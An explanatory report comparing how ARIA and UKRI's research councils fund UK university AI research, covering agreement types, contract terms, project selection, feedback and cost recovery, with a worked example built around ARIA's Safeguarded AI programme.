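# ARIA contracts with universities compared with UK research council grants

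## The two funders and the agreements universities sign

University research groups in the UK can seek public money for work on AI from two bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the large general funder, made up of seven research councils. One of these, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), funds most university computer science. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is much smaller and newer, and exists to fund research that may well fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors both. Their agreements with universities differ in how much of the project's cost the funder pays and how far the funder can redirect the research once it has begun.

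### ARIA and UKRI

Parliament provided for ARIA in a 2022 Act, and the agency legally came into existence in January 2023, according to DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023). It began as an £800 million funder, according to Research Professional News' *Framework agreement sets out funder’s relationship to parent department*. Most of its research money goes out through programmes. A programme director on ARIA's staff designs each programme, recommends which projects to fund and steers them afterwards. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds "creators". It has wide freedom in choosing what to fund, but it answers to parliamentary select committees and the National Audit Office. It expects its results to take about a decade to show.

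UKRI has a broader remit than ARIA. Besides the research councils, it contains Research England, which gives English universities block grants, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* divide most of its money since April 2026 into three "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and help for innovative companies. The first bucket includes competitive "applicant-led" research, where a group proposes its own question. ARIA normally takes applications in response to a published call, so the programme director has framed the problem before any university applies.

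DSIT (2025) published the latest official budget plans for both bodies in October 2025.

| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

In 2026/27 UKRI's budget is about 42 times ARIA's. By 2029/30 the ratio falls to 25, because ARIA's budget grows by about 80% and UKRI's by about 8%. DSIT calls the figures a guide and plans to look for chances to raise ARIA's share each year.

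The totals exaggerate the gap for a computer scientist, because UKRI's total also covers block grants and support for companies. AI funding gives a closer comparison. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* reports that UKRI has £143 million for AI research within its strategic priorities in 2026-27, rising to £397 million in 2029-30. ARIA has put £59 million, spread over several years, into a single AI programme.

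### Safeguarded AI

AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aims to close that gap with formal verification, in which someone specifies mathematically what a system must do and a computer checks a proof that the system does it. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries only some of the situations a system will meet, a proof covers every situation in the specification, though it is only as good as that specification. ARIA is funding open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce such proofs, and it wants to demonstrate the tools on critical systems, such as secure hardware and electricity grid balancing.

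ARIA first divided the programme into three technical areas (TAs). TA1 was to build the mathematical tools, and TA2 was to build specialised AI systems that could use them. TA3 was to try the results in "cyber-physical" settings, where software runs physical equipment or processes, with a quantitative safety guarantee for each use. ARIA has since dropped the original TA2 and shifted TA3 towards cybersecurity. Since May 2026 "TA2" has meant applications, so the label's meaning depends on the date. Building the tools requires university mathematicians and computer scientists who work on modelling and machine-checked proof. The original TA3 could also use engineers and others who knew a field such as energy or medicine well enough to model it. Universities share the programme with companies such as the start-up HASH, which leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains.

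### A grant that looks like a contract

In its register of awards for spring 2025, ARIA (2025) recorded a grant of £5,997,276 to the University of Reading for five years of work on climate tipping points. The register lists the university under "Supplier" and the amount under "Total Contract Value", which may explain why people often call ARIA's agreements with universities "contracts". In the next quarter's register, ARIA (2025) recorded another Reading award, of £1,970,786, also as a grant. The Manufacturing Technology Centre, a company with a three-month Safeguarded AI project, had a contract.

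ARIA's *Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services* are for buying services. A university doing academic research, by contrast, carries out a project that it proposed. ARIA covers costs but pays no profit margin, and the university normally keeps the intellectual property.

The word "contract" fairly describes how ARIA and a university make their agreement, though it is misleading about what ARIA is paying for. Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), version 1.6 of the template for universities, an authorised signatory on each side signs the letter, and both parties confirm that they intend it to be legally binding. The courts of England and Wales have jurisdiction over disputes.

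### Which of the four agreements applies

ARIA uses four funding agreements and chooses between them by looking at who the recipient is and what kind of work it will do.

The starting point is whether the recipient is an "Enterprise" under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which restricts public support for particular businesses. An Enterprise is an organisation that offers goods or services on a market, regardless of its ownership, its legal form or whether it makes a profit, so a charity or a government agency can be one. An organisation that does both market and non-market work is an Enterprise only for the market part. Universities are therefore generally not Enterprises when they teach or do academic research.

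For an Enterprise, the choice of agreement then depends on how mature the technology is. ARIA measures this in technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, where someone has observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system has been proven in use. ARIA treats levels 1 to 3 as basic research and levels 3 to 6 as more mature research and development. A university that is not acting as an Enterprise uses one agreement for all levels from 1 to 6.

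| Recipient | Kind of work | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Not an Enterprise, such as a university doing academic research | TRLs 1–6 | Standard Grant Agreement |
| Enterprise | Basic research, TRLs 1–3 | Basic Research Grant Agreement |
| Enterprise | More mature research, TRLs 3–6 | Research Contract Agreement |
| Individual outside any organisation and not an Enterprise | No TRL band given | Research Grant to an Individual |

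Level 3 falls in both bands for Enterprises, so in borderline cases the purpose of the work is a better guide than the level alone. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024) is for work done mainly to gain new knowledge, with no particular application in view.

ARIA needs more than one form of agreement because of subsidy law. In the Standard Grant Agreement, ARIA relies on the project not being an economic activity (clause 14.1). The corresponding clause in the basic research grant relies instead on the project having no commercial application in view. Under ARIA's *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), a company does research "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes", which makes ARIA the customer.

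ARIA gives the example of a research organisation inside a university that does contract research for a pharmaceutical company on a commercial basis. The organisation is an Enterprise for that work, even though the university is generally not one. If ARIA funded commercial work of that kind there on a device at TRL 5, the organisation would sign a Research Contract Agreement under ARIA's rule. If it were instead doing basic research at TRL 2 as an Enterprise, it would sign a Basic Research Grant Agreement. An academic group in the same university, studying the same TRL 5 device as part of its ordinary research, would sign the Standard Grant Agreement.

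The classification is worth getting right before the university signs. Under clause 14 of the Standard Grant Agreement, the university must take all reasonable steps to keep the project non-economic. ARIA will stop future payments, and may ask for money back, if subsidy law requires it. Similarly, UKRI will suspend a grant, and may reclaim it, if the university has received aid in breach of the Act. ARIA suggests that organisations unsure of their status may need independent advice.

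### Costs, milestones and foreground IP

Four terms recur in both funders' documents or in ARIA's alone.

**Full economic cost (fEC)** is the whole cost of a project to a university, including researchers' time, laboratory consumables, and a share of buildings, equipment renewal and central services. Under UKRI's definition, a university that recovered this cost on everything it did would cover all its direct and indirect costs and still have enough to reinvest adequately in its infrastructure. Indirect costs are shared costs that can't be traced to a single project, such as the library, the finance office and general IT. UKRI defines a "grant" as support for only a proportion of fEC, usually 80%, whereas ARIA pays 100% of eligible costs.

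The **Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC)** is the method UK universities use to calculate fEC. UKRI requires TRAC or an equivalent. ARIA asks universities to show how they calculated their overheads, and accepts TRAC calculations as evidence.

A **milestone** is an agreed result with a date, which ARIA uses to judge progress. Version 1.6 of the template instead lists "Agreed Outputs" in a table, with a measure and a date for each. ARIA's *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025), an August agreement with Southern Cross University in Australia, uses version 1.7, which calls them milestones. This version also defines a "Go/No-Go Milestone", a point at which ARIA decides, at its sole discretion, whether a project continues.

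**Foreground IP** is the intellectual property in a project's results, which ARIA defines to include data, techniques and software as well as inventions. **Background IP** is intellectual property that a party already had, or developed separately, and used in the project. If a group brings its own proof-checking program to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and writes a new modelling language with ARIA's money, the program is background IP and the language is foreground IP.

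### How the terms can change

UKRI may amend its standard grant terms "at any time" under RGC 1, the first of the conditions as they stood in June 2026. The latest version applies immediately to all grants, including those already running, unless UKRI states otherwise. If UKRI adds a reporting duty in the third year of a four-year grant, for example, the university has to comply and find the cost within the grant's existing cash limit. It can ask for more money only if the change alone has pushed spending over that limit, and UKRI treats such requests as exceptional. Any special conditions that a council attached to the grant stay in force when the standard terms change, but UKRI may amend those too.

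ARIA cannot change a signed agreement on its own, because clause 26 of the Standard Grant Agreement makes a variation valid only if both parties agree it in writing and sign it. ARIA does revise its template, but a new version binds only the universities that sign it. The template had reached version 1.3 by March 2023 (ARIA, 2023), version 1.6 followed in October 2024, and version 1.7 was in use by August 2025.

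That protection also means that a group on an older version stays bound by its stricter rules unless it obtains a signed variation. Version 1.6 bars a university from taking money from any third party for the same activities, while version 1.7 bars only money from the UK government. Version 1.6 also lets ARIA ask about a project's impact indefinitely, but under version 1.7 it can do so only until ten years after the funding ends.

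Universities can also negotiate ARIA's terms before signing. Paragraph 5 of ARIA's grant letter is left blank for agreed amendments to the standard conditions. The letter takes precedence if it conflicts with those conditions, so an amendment would prevail. UKRI's standard terms have no equivalent space, and a university has ten working days from the issue of the grant agreement to accept UKRI's offer.

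It is hard to judge how much universities win in these negotiations. Paragraph 5 of the Southern Cross agreement reads "Not Used". The conditions do depart from the template, but in a way that suits ARIA's programme. Clause 15.4 requires the university to place patents and experimental data under a pledge covering climate and weather technologies. ARIA dated the letter Friday 22 August 2025 and set the offer to expire the following Monday, so any real bargaining must have happened earlier. This is a single agreement with an overseas university, and a large UK university with its own contracts office may well do better.

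The research can change even though the terms are fixed. Under clause 2.3, a university may not "unreasonably withhold, condition or delay" its agreement when ARIA asks to change the project activities or the amount of the grant. A university that wants to change the activities needs ARIA's prior written agreement under clause 2.2, but ARIA has no matching duty to be reasonable about giving it. Clause 2.3 does not mention the ownership of results or the other general conditions, so a university appears free to refuse changes to those.

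The agreement doesn't define "unreasonably". A university could presumably refuse a request that conflicted with its ethics approval, but it would have a weaker case if the team simply preferred its original question. Either side can end the agreement on 60 days' notice, so they may never settle whether a refusal was reasonable. A company on a Research Contract Agreement has slightly more procedural protection, since ARIA must give it at least 30 days' written notice of a proposed change and explain why. The university version has no notice period for changes.

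UKRI's standard terms contain no counterpart to clause 2.3. When a university wants to make significant changes, it must consult UKRI, which may then ask for a revised proposal. UKRI has more freedom over money. It may vary the value of a grant without the university's consent, in line with official inflation figures or because government decisions have affected UKRI's own funding.

ARIA's terms on money have become less clear. In version 1.6, clause 6.3 requires a written variation for any change to the grant that follows one of ARIA's regular reviews. Version 1.7 of the clause lists the kinds of change that need one and leaves out increases and decreases in the grant. On one reading, ARIA can now cut a grant after a review without the university's signature. But clause 2.3 still requires a written variation for any agreed change to the amount, and clause 26 still requires two signatures.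 A university signing version 1.7 could use paragraph 5 to settle the question.

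## Who decides which projects are funded

At ARIA, a programme director takes advice from outside experts and recommends which projects to fund, and the chief executive approves the selection. At EPSRC, outside experts rank the applications, and a member of staff works out how far down the ranking the budget will reach. UKRI has also begun to run calls in which applicants review each other's proposals.

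Suppose a group wants to build AI controllers that manage grid batteries using a short list of rules, so that a proof checker can verify their decisions. The group could plausibly apply to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, to EPSRC for a standard grant, or to the call on explainable AI that UKRI opened in August 2026.

### Before anyone applies

An ARIA programme director first publishes a programme thesis, which describes a research problem and argues for a way of attacking it. A call for proposals follows. Researchers can influence the director through workshops and feedback while the director is developing the programme, but once a call opens, ARIA staff can't meet potential applicants one to one. The battery group therefore has most influence over the scope well before it writes a proposal. If the call doesn't cover AI controllers, ARIA will reject the proposal without a full review, no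 matter how good the engineering is.

A research group can apply for an EPSRC standard grant at any time of year and chooses its own question. In mathematics, these grants last at least three years and are worth £300,000 to £1.2 million (Harman, *EPSRC Update*, 2026).

ARIA doesn't cap the number of applications an organisation can submit, but UKRI increasingly does in calls where it expects high demand. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) gives the example of a doctoral training call that let each organisation lead only one application. In another call, UKRI set each organisation's limit by the size of its research staff. Under such caps, the university has to choose which proposals to send, so the battery group's proposal is judged first by its own colleagues. Salmon cites a UKRI-commissioned review of peer review that warned, on anecdotal evidence, that universities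 may be less experienced at selection.

### ARIA's route from concept paper to portfolio

ARIA (2024) described its usual selection process in June 2024. Applicants first submit a concept paper of no more than three pages. An ARIA staff member checks the applicants' identity and the paper's format, and looks for national security risks and conflicts of interest. A technical member of staff then checks that the idea is within the scope of the call. If it is, the programme director and at least one outside reviewer assess its merits, and ARIA tells the applicants whether it encourages them to submit a full proposal. This is only advice, so applicants who are discouraged can still submit one.

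The full proposal covers the technical plan, the team, and practical matters such as the budget and intellectual property. After the same initial checks, the director and at least three other experts review it. At least two of those experts must come from outside ARIA.

Reviewers score a proposal on each criterion in the call and then give it an overall score, which is neither the sum nor the average of the others. A reviewer might mark a proposal down for its project management and still give it a top overall score because the technical idea is strong. ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning that they are stronger on some criteria than on others.

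The reviewers' scores are advisory. Reviewers don't rank the proposals against each other, and no reviewer can advance or reject one. They discuss each proposal with the director, who can ask applicants about anything unclear. The director then proposes a portfolio of projects that together serve the programme's goals and defends it at a formal selection meeting. The director may change the portfolio after that discussion. The chief executive then approves or refuses the final version, working from a case the director has prepared.

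ARIA varies these steps between funding calls. The original TA2 of Safeguarded AI, an £18 million competition that ARIA later cancelled, did not ask for a concept paper. Instead, ARIA added a quality check before the full review. It could reject a proposal at this stage only if the programme director and a technical member of staff, reading it independently, both judged it too weak. ARIA also planned a second phase, in which the director and reviewers would meet the shortlisted applicants.

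### EPSRC's reviewers, panel and programme manager

According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, experts first assess an application separately against published criteria. Where possible, the group can respond to their comments before a panel meets. For example, if a reviewer objects that a short list of rules can't account for battery ageing, the group can explain how it would handle ageing, and the panel can weigh the answer. ARIA's process has no equivalent right of reply, so the group can only answer the questions a director chooses to ask.

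The panel then compares the applications and ranks them. An EPSRC programme manager uses the ranking to decide how many the budget will cover, and the panel's chair agrees the cut-off point, according to EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal*. Despite the similar job title, the manager has much less power than an ARIA programme director, because the panel decides the order in which projects are funded.

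EPSRC funded 26% of applications in 2022–23, down from 36% two years earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council success rates fall budgets tighten*. Those rates exclude studentships and fellowships. UKRI as a whole made 3,567 awards from 19,082 applications in 2025–26, a rate of 19%, down from 27% two years earlier, according to its *Statistical Publication*. The UKRI total includes companies' applications to Innovate UK, so a computer science group can't use it to estimate its own chances.

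UKRI's success rate fell between 2023–24 and 2025–26 because the number of awards dropped by 53%, while the number of applications it assessed dropped by about 32%. UKRI had paused some calls and was committing less money up front, and large programmes from the previous spending period were winding down. Because applications fell over those two years, AI tools that make them quicker to write don't explain the lower success rate. Organisations still submitted 35% more applications in 2025–26 than in 2019–20.

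EPSRC aims to tell 90% of applicants the outcome within 26 weeks, according to its *Our service standards* page, last updated in 2023. Oxford Mathematical Institute's *EPSRC standard grants* puts the typical wait at up to five months. UKRI plans to at least halve grant processing times by 2031. ARIA's description of its process gives no deadline for a decision.

### The explainable AI call

The UKRI call closest to an ARIA programme is *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a recent call for research on explainable AI, or how people can understand what AI systems do and why. In it, UKRI asks for speculative, high-risk research and accepts that some of it will fail. The battery group could apply under "imposed explainability", which means designing a system so that people can interpret it.

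Each project can have a full economic cost of up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80% (up to £482,000). Projects last up to two years. UKRI has up to £10 million to spend, enough for about 20 projects of the maximum size.

UKRI uses distributed peer review for this call, which means that applicants assess each other's proposals. Each team nominates either one member to review about eight applications or two members to review about four each, and they have three weeks. If a team misses the deadline without a good reason, UKRI automatically rejects its application. If 120 teams applied, they would write 960 reviews, eight for each application, and UKRI would not have to recruit outside reviewers.

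Applicants might mark down their rivals, so UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*, the rulebook for the call, splits the applications into two pools. Teams in pool A review only applications from pool B, and vice versa. UKRI ranks each pool separately, so a team can't improve its own rank by giving harsh scores. UKRI also avoids having two teams review each other, and nobody reviews an application from their own institution. Independent moderators look for reviewers who consistently give low scores without justifying them, and UKRI may drop those reviewers' own applications.

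The protection covers the ranking but may not cover the final choice, because UKRI may then balance its awards across research areas. The battery group might improve its chances at that stage by marking down the only other proposal on battery controllers, which is in the opposite pool. But it would have to guess that UKRI would fund only one of the two, and would still need to write a convincing review, so the temptation is probably small.

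Reviewers score each application from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional), and UKRI ranks the applications in each pool by their average score. It then sorts them into three tiers, giving priority to tier 1, considering tier 2 and ruling out tier 3. Applicants can't respond to the reviews, and no panel meets. UKRI makes the final decision.

The method is faster than ordinary peer review. In a 2025 pilot, it cut the time between the application deadline and the funding decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. For the explainable AI call, UKRI allowed 15 weeks between the application deadline, 20 October 2026, and the required project start date, 1 February 2027. EPSRC's standard allows 26 weeks for the decision alone.

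### How an average and a portfolio can disagree

Suppose the battery proposal is in the same pool as one that refines an established method of explaining what a controller does. Half the reviewers of the battery proposal think it could change the field, and the other half think it won't work. Everyone who reviews the second proposal thinks it is very good.

| Proposal | Scores from eight reviewers | Average |
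|---|---|---|
| Battery controllers | 6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3.75 |
| Refined method | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

The refined method ranks above the battery proposal, even though four people called the battery proposal exceptional and nobody said the same of the refined method. If the line between tiers 2 and 3 fell between the two proposals, UKRI could not fund the battery proposal. UKRI's later balancing applies only to applications still in contention.

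Moderation could reverse the order. UKRI's moderators look at applications with sharply divided scores and advise on whether to exclude any reviews. If they excluded one of the 1s because the reviewer hadn't justified it, the battery proposal's average would rise to 4.14, above its rival's. A single moderator's decision can therefore affect the ranking more than whether one reviewer rates a proposal "good" or "very good".

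An ARIA director comparing the same proposals could reasonably choose the battery proposal, despite its lower average and lower chance of success. Suppose the director already funds one project using the established method and gives that method a 50% chance of working. Funding the refinement might make the result better, but the chance of getting at least one working approach would stay at 50%, because the refined version will fail if the established method does. The battery proposal has only a 20% chance of success, but it relies on a different idea. Funding it raises the chance that at least one approach works to 60%, because both fail only 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8).

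This reasoning depends on the accuracy of the director's estimates. If the sceptical reviewers are right and the battery idea has only a 2% chance of success, funding it raises the overall chance from 50% to 51%, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere. A director might also have a good reason to choose the refined method, such as three other teams in the programme needing a dependable tool within a year.

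### Conflicts of interest, public records and feedback

Because funding decisions depend heavily on one programme director's judgement, ARIA's rules on conflicts of interest focus on the director. Directors must withdraw from any decision involving a party with whom they have a real or apparent conflict. They can't see the proposal, and another programme director leads its evaluation. ARIA also checks outside reviewers for conflicts. Its staff and their families can't apply for funding, nor can any organisation they control or help to direct. Board members and advisers can't see proposals or take part in the decisions.

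Reviewers are only partly independent of the programme director. ARIA says they work at arm's length, but the director reviews the same proposals and then discusses them with the reviewers. The outside experts can disagree with the director in front of colleagues, but their scores can't block a recommendation. The stronger check is that directors have to justify their choices internally, at the selection meeting and to the chief executive.

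Outsiders have little access to an ARIA director's written case for funding a project. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information it holds, subject to exemptions. The Act covers UKRI, but Parliament left ARIA outside it. Ministers argued that handling requests would burden a small agency. An applicant rejected by UKRI could ask for records of how it reached its decision, though UKRI might withhold confidential or personal information. An applicant rejected by ARIA has no right under the Act to see the director's case for choosing someone else's project. The Act also covers universities, so a journalist could ask one for its correspondence with ARIA, but the university wouldn't normally hold ARIA's internal reasoning.

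Both funders publish the names of those they fund. EPSRC also aims to publish each panel's membership about a month after the panel meets, and it maintains a public dashboard of outcomes, last updated in November 2026. The dashboard leaves out applications that never went to a panel, so it is unclear how it will cover the explainable AI call, which has no panel but whose results UKRI has promised to publish there.

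The funders differ most clearly in the feedback they give unsuccessful applicants. EPSRC sends them all the reviewers' comments and, in exceptional cases, feedback from the panel. In the explainable AI call, applicants receive their peers' comments unedited. ARIA says in its guidance, as of May 2026, that it can't give feedback on unsuccessful applications. The only signal a group may get about its idea is whether ARIA encouraged a full proposal after the concept paper.

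Feedback from ARIA would be particularly useful, because a director may reject a strong proposal just for overlapping with another project. Without it, the battery group would not know whether to fix its idea, abandon it or offer it to another funder. In the original TA2 competition, ARIA classed proposals that failed the quality check as "not compliant or non-eligible", so a group with a weak proposal might have thought it had made an administrative mistake.

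ARIA lets a group apply again, although it prefers a materially different proposal. UKRI is stricter. In the explainable AI call, it refuses uninvited resubmissions of projects already submitted to UKRI "or any other funder". If the battery group had applied to ARIA first and been rejected, it could not have submitted the same project to this call without an invitation. A group whose idea suits both funders should check the resubmission rules before deciding where to apply first.

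### AI in applications and reviews

Both funders let applicants use AI tools. ARIA asks them to be careful and to follow their own institution's policies. UKRI's rules, set out in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, are more detailed. Applicants must not have AI write a whole application, or a section of one, without human involvement. UKRI expects them to disclose substantial uses, such as generating hypotheses, but not minor ones, such as correcting English. Disclosure doesn't affect the assessment, and reviewers must not speculate about whether an applicant used AI.

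UKRI's reviewers may use generative AI only to polish the language of a review, and may not enter any part of the application into the tool. The explainable AI call repeats this permission, but the separate rulebook for that call forbids any use of generative AI in preparing reviews. ARIA's description of its selection process has no rule on generative AI, though outside reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, which would presumably bar them from pasting a proposal into a public chatbot.

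CRANE, a cybersecurity research network, distributes EPSRC money to pilot projects, according to its *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the network had used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a call before any person had read them. CRANE agreed to redo the review after academics objected, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

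The Innovation Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommended that UKRI use AI for administrative work such as pre-screening applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. CRANE's case shows that this distinction is difficult to maintain, because rejecting a proposal at an automatic screen is a final funding decision. Using AI to sort applications by topic, or to flag weak ones for a person to read, would avoid the problem.

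UKRI is planning a trial in which AI assesses old applications, so that researchers can compare its conclusions with UKRI's decisions. The result won't affect anyone's funding. The trial can't show by itself whether the past panels were right, because that would require following what happened to the research, including projects that UKRI turned down.

### Is it wise to give one person so much say?

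Supporters of ARIA's approach argue that committees favour proposals that nobody dislikes, so unusual ideas lose. The battery example shows how this can happen even when every reviewer is honest and competent. Defenders of peer review can reply that a split among reviewers is also a warning, since the four sceptics may have seen a real flaw. A funder can also ask for risk directly, as UKRI did by making "risk and reward" a criterion in the explainable AI call. That helps if reviewers had been marking the proposal down for being risky, but much less if they think the idea is wrong.

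A stronger argument for having a director choose projects is that some projects depend on one another. In Safeguarded AI, a proof tool is of little use unless other teams write specifications in a form it can read. A panel ranking proposals one at a time could easily fund three tools and no specifications. But if a programme's thesis is wrong, every project chosen to serve it suffers at once, whereas EPSRC's standard grants spread money across questions that many different groups chose. ARIA reduces its overall risk by running several programmes under different directors, but this is little help to a researcher who thinks Safeguarded AI has the wrong approach, because ARIA has no rival programme on the same problem.

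ARIA's process can also save applicants time. UKRI's overall success rate is 19%, so about four in five applications fail, usually after applicants have written them in full. At ARIA, a group can find out after writing a three-page concept paper that the director isn't interested. UKRI already asks for short outlines first in some calls, and could do so in more without needing powerful directors.

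Critics worry about favouritism because an ARIA director who has spent months running workshops will know some of the applicants and may prefer those who share the programme's assumptions. ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules can address family ties and financial interests, but intellectual sympathy is much harder to police. Peer reviewers also have loyalties and rivalries, but each has less influence over the decision. In a call with eight reviews, a reviewer who unfairly gives a 1 instead of a 5 lowers the average by half a point, which may not change the outcome. An ARIA director with the same prejudice could leave the proposal out of the portfolio, and the applicant would never learn why.

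UKRI is moving slightly towards ARIA's model. Since October 2026 it has given its programme directors more freedom to choose how to assess applications, and it is testing whether staff can reject weak ones before peer review. Choosing how to assess applications is still very different from choosing which ones to fund. Rejecting them before peer review is closer to that, because staff do it on their own judgement.

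The weakest part of ARIA's system is that it gives rejected applicants no feedback. ARIA's reviewers already score every full proposal that reaches them. ARIA could send those assessments to the applicants, with a line on whether the project overlapped with another, and still leave the choice entirely to the director. This would take some staff time, and reviewers might write less frankly if they knew that applicants would read their comments, but EPSRC's reviewers already write knowing this.

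## Which costs are paid and how they are claimed

ARIA pays 100% of eligible costs, while UKRI usually pays 80% of full economic cost. The amount ARIA pays depends on how the university calculates its overheads, and under one of the methods ARIA allows, a typical university project would get less from ARIA than from UKRI. ARIA pays in arrears and checks spending claim by claim, whereas UKRI pays to a schedule and settles the balance at the end.

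### What UKRI's 80% covers

UKRI groups costs by how the university calculates them. "Directly incurred" costs are those the university can trace to the project, such as the salary of a researcher hired for the work, and the university charges what it actually spends. "Directly allocated" costs cover resources the project shares with other work, such as buildings, pooled technicians and often the lead academic's time, and the university charges for these using estimates. The university adds indirect costs at a set rate per full-time researcher. UKRI pays 80% of all three.

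UKRI pays 100% of a few costs that it calls "exceptions", including social surveys by outside contractors. If a group paid a polling firm £50,000 to survey the public about AI, UKRI would cover all of it, but it would cover only £40,000 of most other subcontracts of that size. Individual calls can add exceptions, and doctoral students' costs follow separate rules.

Under RGC 2.7 of UKRI's standard terms, the university must commit the part of the full economic cost that the grant does not cover before the project starts. On a £600,000 project, that is £120,000. Some of this will be for salaries and buildings the university would pay for anyway, but it still has to cover them from other income, such as its block grant or tuition fees.

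Money from a company reduces the university's share only slightly. If a battery manufacturer put £60,000 towards the project, UKRI would pay 80% of the remaining £540,000 (£432,000), and the university would still have to cover £108,000.

### What ARIA means by 100%

ARIA gives two reasons for paying the full cost of research. First, it expects its projects to strain the usual pace and incentives of university research, and it wants universities to have no financial reason to resist. Second, it wants to be fair to universities with little other income to subsidise research. A university that loses £120,000 on every £600,000 project may have to limit how many it takes on, however good its researchers are. In return for paying the full cost, ARIA limits the stake a university can take in companies that use the results.

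The 100% applies only to eligible costs. ARIA expects each cost to be necessary for the project, good value for money and clearly justified. For indirect costs, ARIA (2026) offers three methods:

- a flat rate of 25% of labour costs plus 5% of all other costs, which needs no further justification
- the organisation's own overhead rate, if it uses the rate consistently and can support it with financial data that ARIA can verify
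- full economic costing, using a recognised method such as TRAC, with evidence that an auditor could check.

ARIA can reject an overhead calculation it thinks the university has not justified. In its advice to applicants, ARIA tells universities they may use full economic costing and presents the flat rate as an option for other organisations. But its 2026 guidance does not bar universities from using the flat rate, and a group in a hurry might choose it because it needs no supporting calculations.

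### The same project under each method

As an illustration, suppose the battery group's project needs £300,000 for labour, £60,000 for other direct costs such as travel and cloud computing, and £240,000 for indirect costs and estates (the project's share of the cost of university buildings). Its full economic cost is then £600,000, just under the limit in UKRI's explainable AI call.

| Funder and method | Funder pays | University finds | Share of full cost |
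|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, 80% of full economic cost | £480,000 | £120,000 | 80% |
| ARIA, TRAC-based full costing | £600,000 | £0 | 100% |
| ARIA, flat rate | £438,000 | £162,000 | 73% |

The flat rate adds £75,000 for labour (25% of £300,000) and £3,000 for other costs (5% of £60,000), a total of £78,000 towards estates and indirect costs of £240,000. ARIA would still pay 100% of what it counts as eligible, but the university would have to cover £42,000 more than under UKRI.

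If the university used its own overhead rate, for example 50% of labour costs, ARIA would pay £510,000.

ARIA, at its flat rate, and UKRI, at 80% of full economic cost, would both pay £438,000 if the project's estates and indirect costs were £187,500, making the full economic cost £547,500. UKRI would pay more than ARIA if estates and indirect costs were higher, and less if they were lower. For a project with a different budget, the two funders pay the same when estates and indirect costs equal 56.25% of labour costs plus 31.25% of other direct costs.

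Most universities' overheads are probably well above that point. For 2025–26, the middle half of universities have indirect cost rates between £57,503 and £68,839 per full-time member of staff, according to UKRI's *Funding assurance programme*. Estates rates for staff who don't need a laboratory add between £7,328 and £11,707, which brings the total to roughly £65,000 to £81,000 a year for each researcher.

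If the £300,000 of labour paid for four years of researchers' time at £75,000 a year, estates and indirect costs would be about £259,000 to £322,000, and the flat rate would cover only 64% to 71% of the full economic cost. To break even with UKRI, each researcher would have to cost at least £104,000 a year, because the same labour budget would then pay for fewer researchers, which would lower the estates and indirect costs.

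A university that already has TRAC rates should use them. The flat rate suits an organisation with low overheads better, such as a start-up whose engineers work from home.

### Why universities recover less than UKRI's 80%

In practice, universities often recover less than 80% of their costs on UKRI projects. *Invisible Obligations* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2026) lists three causes from earlier research: the cost of equipment and facilities, under-costed staff time, and inflation.

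Under-costing often starts with the applicant. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) reports that researchers may ask for less than a project will cost because they think a cheaper bid looks more competitive. They may also budget for less staff time than the work needs, to fit under a call's funding limit. Suppose the battery project needed £650,000, but the group cut its budgeted hours to meet the explainable AI call's limit. UKRI would pay £482,000, which is 74% of the real cost.

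UKRI is trying to discourage applicants from trimming their budgets to improve their chances. *Accurately costing projects to improve research financial sustainability*, which UKRI published in July 2026, calls the belief that assessors prefer cheaper bids "misleading", but it gives no figures on how cost affects reviewers' scores, so applicants have to take this on trust. UKRI lets peer reviewers see all the costs in an application, and some may well be influenced by them. The better training UKRI has promised for assessors should help, but applicants will still have a reason to trim their budgets as long as calls have fixed limits.

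Matched funding, meaning money or help in kind that the university offers on top of its usual 20%, has a similar effect. If the university added £60,000 of computing to the battery project, the full cost would rise to £660,000 but UKRI would still pay £480,000, so its share would fall to 73%. UKRI said in 2025 that it does not expect matched funding by default, although particular schemes may still require it.

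ARIA has done less to remove these incentives. It doesn't require matched funding, but it welcomes contributions that would make a project more likely to succeed and treats them as strengthening the proposal. It also lets universities bid for less than their full economic cost and considers this in its evaluation. A university that badly wants to join Safeguarded AI might therefore bid for less than 100% of its costs. ARIA could avoid this by telling reviewers to ignore university contributions unless the project needs them.

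Other costs fall outside any one project's budget. Vorley and colleagues interviewed leaders responsible for research support about the hidden costs of helping researchers apply for and run grants, and found that some universities had responded by limiting internally funded research time, and others by reducing support for applicants and award holders. UKRI treats preparing proposals as an indirect cost, so a university recovers some of this spending through the overheads on successful projects. If one application in five succeeds and each takes £8,000 of staff time, for example, the university spends £40,000 on applications for every award.

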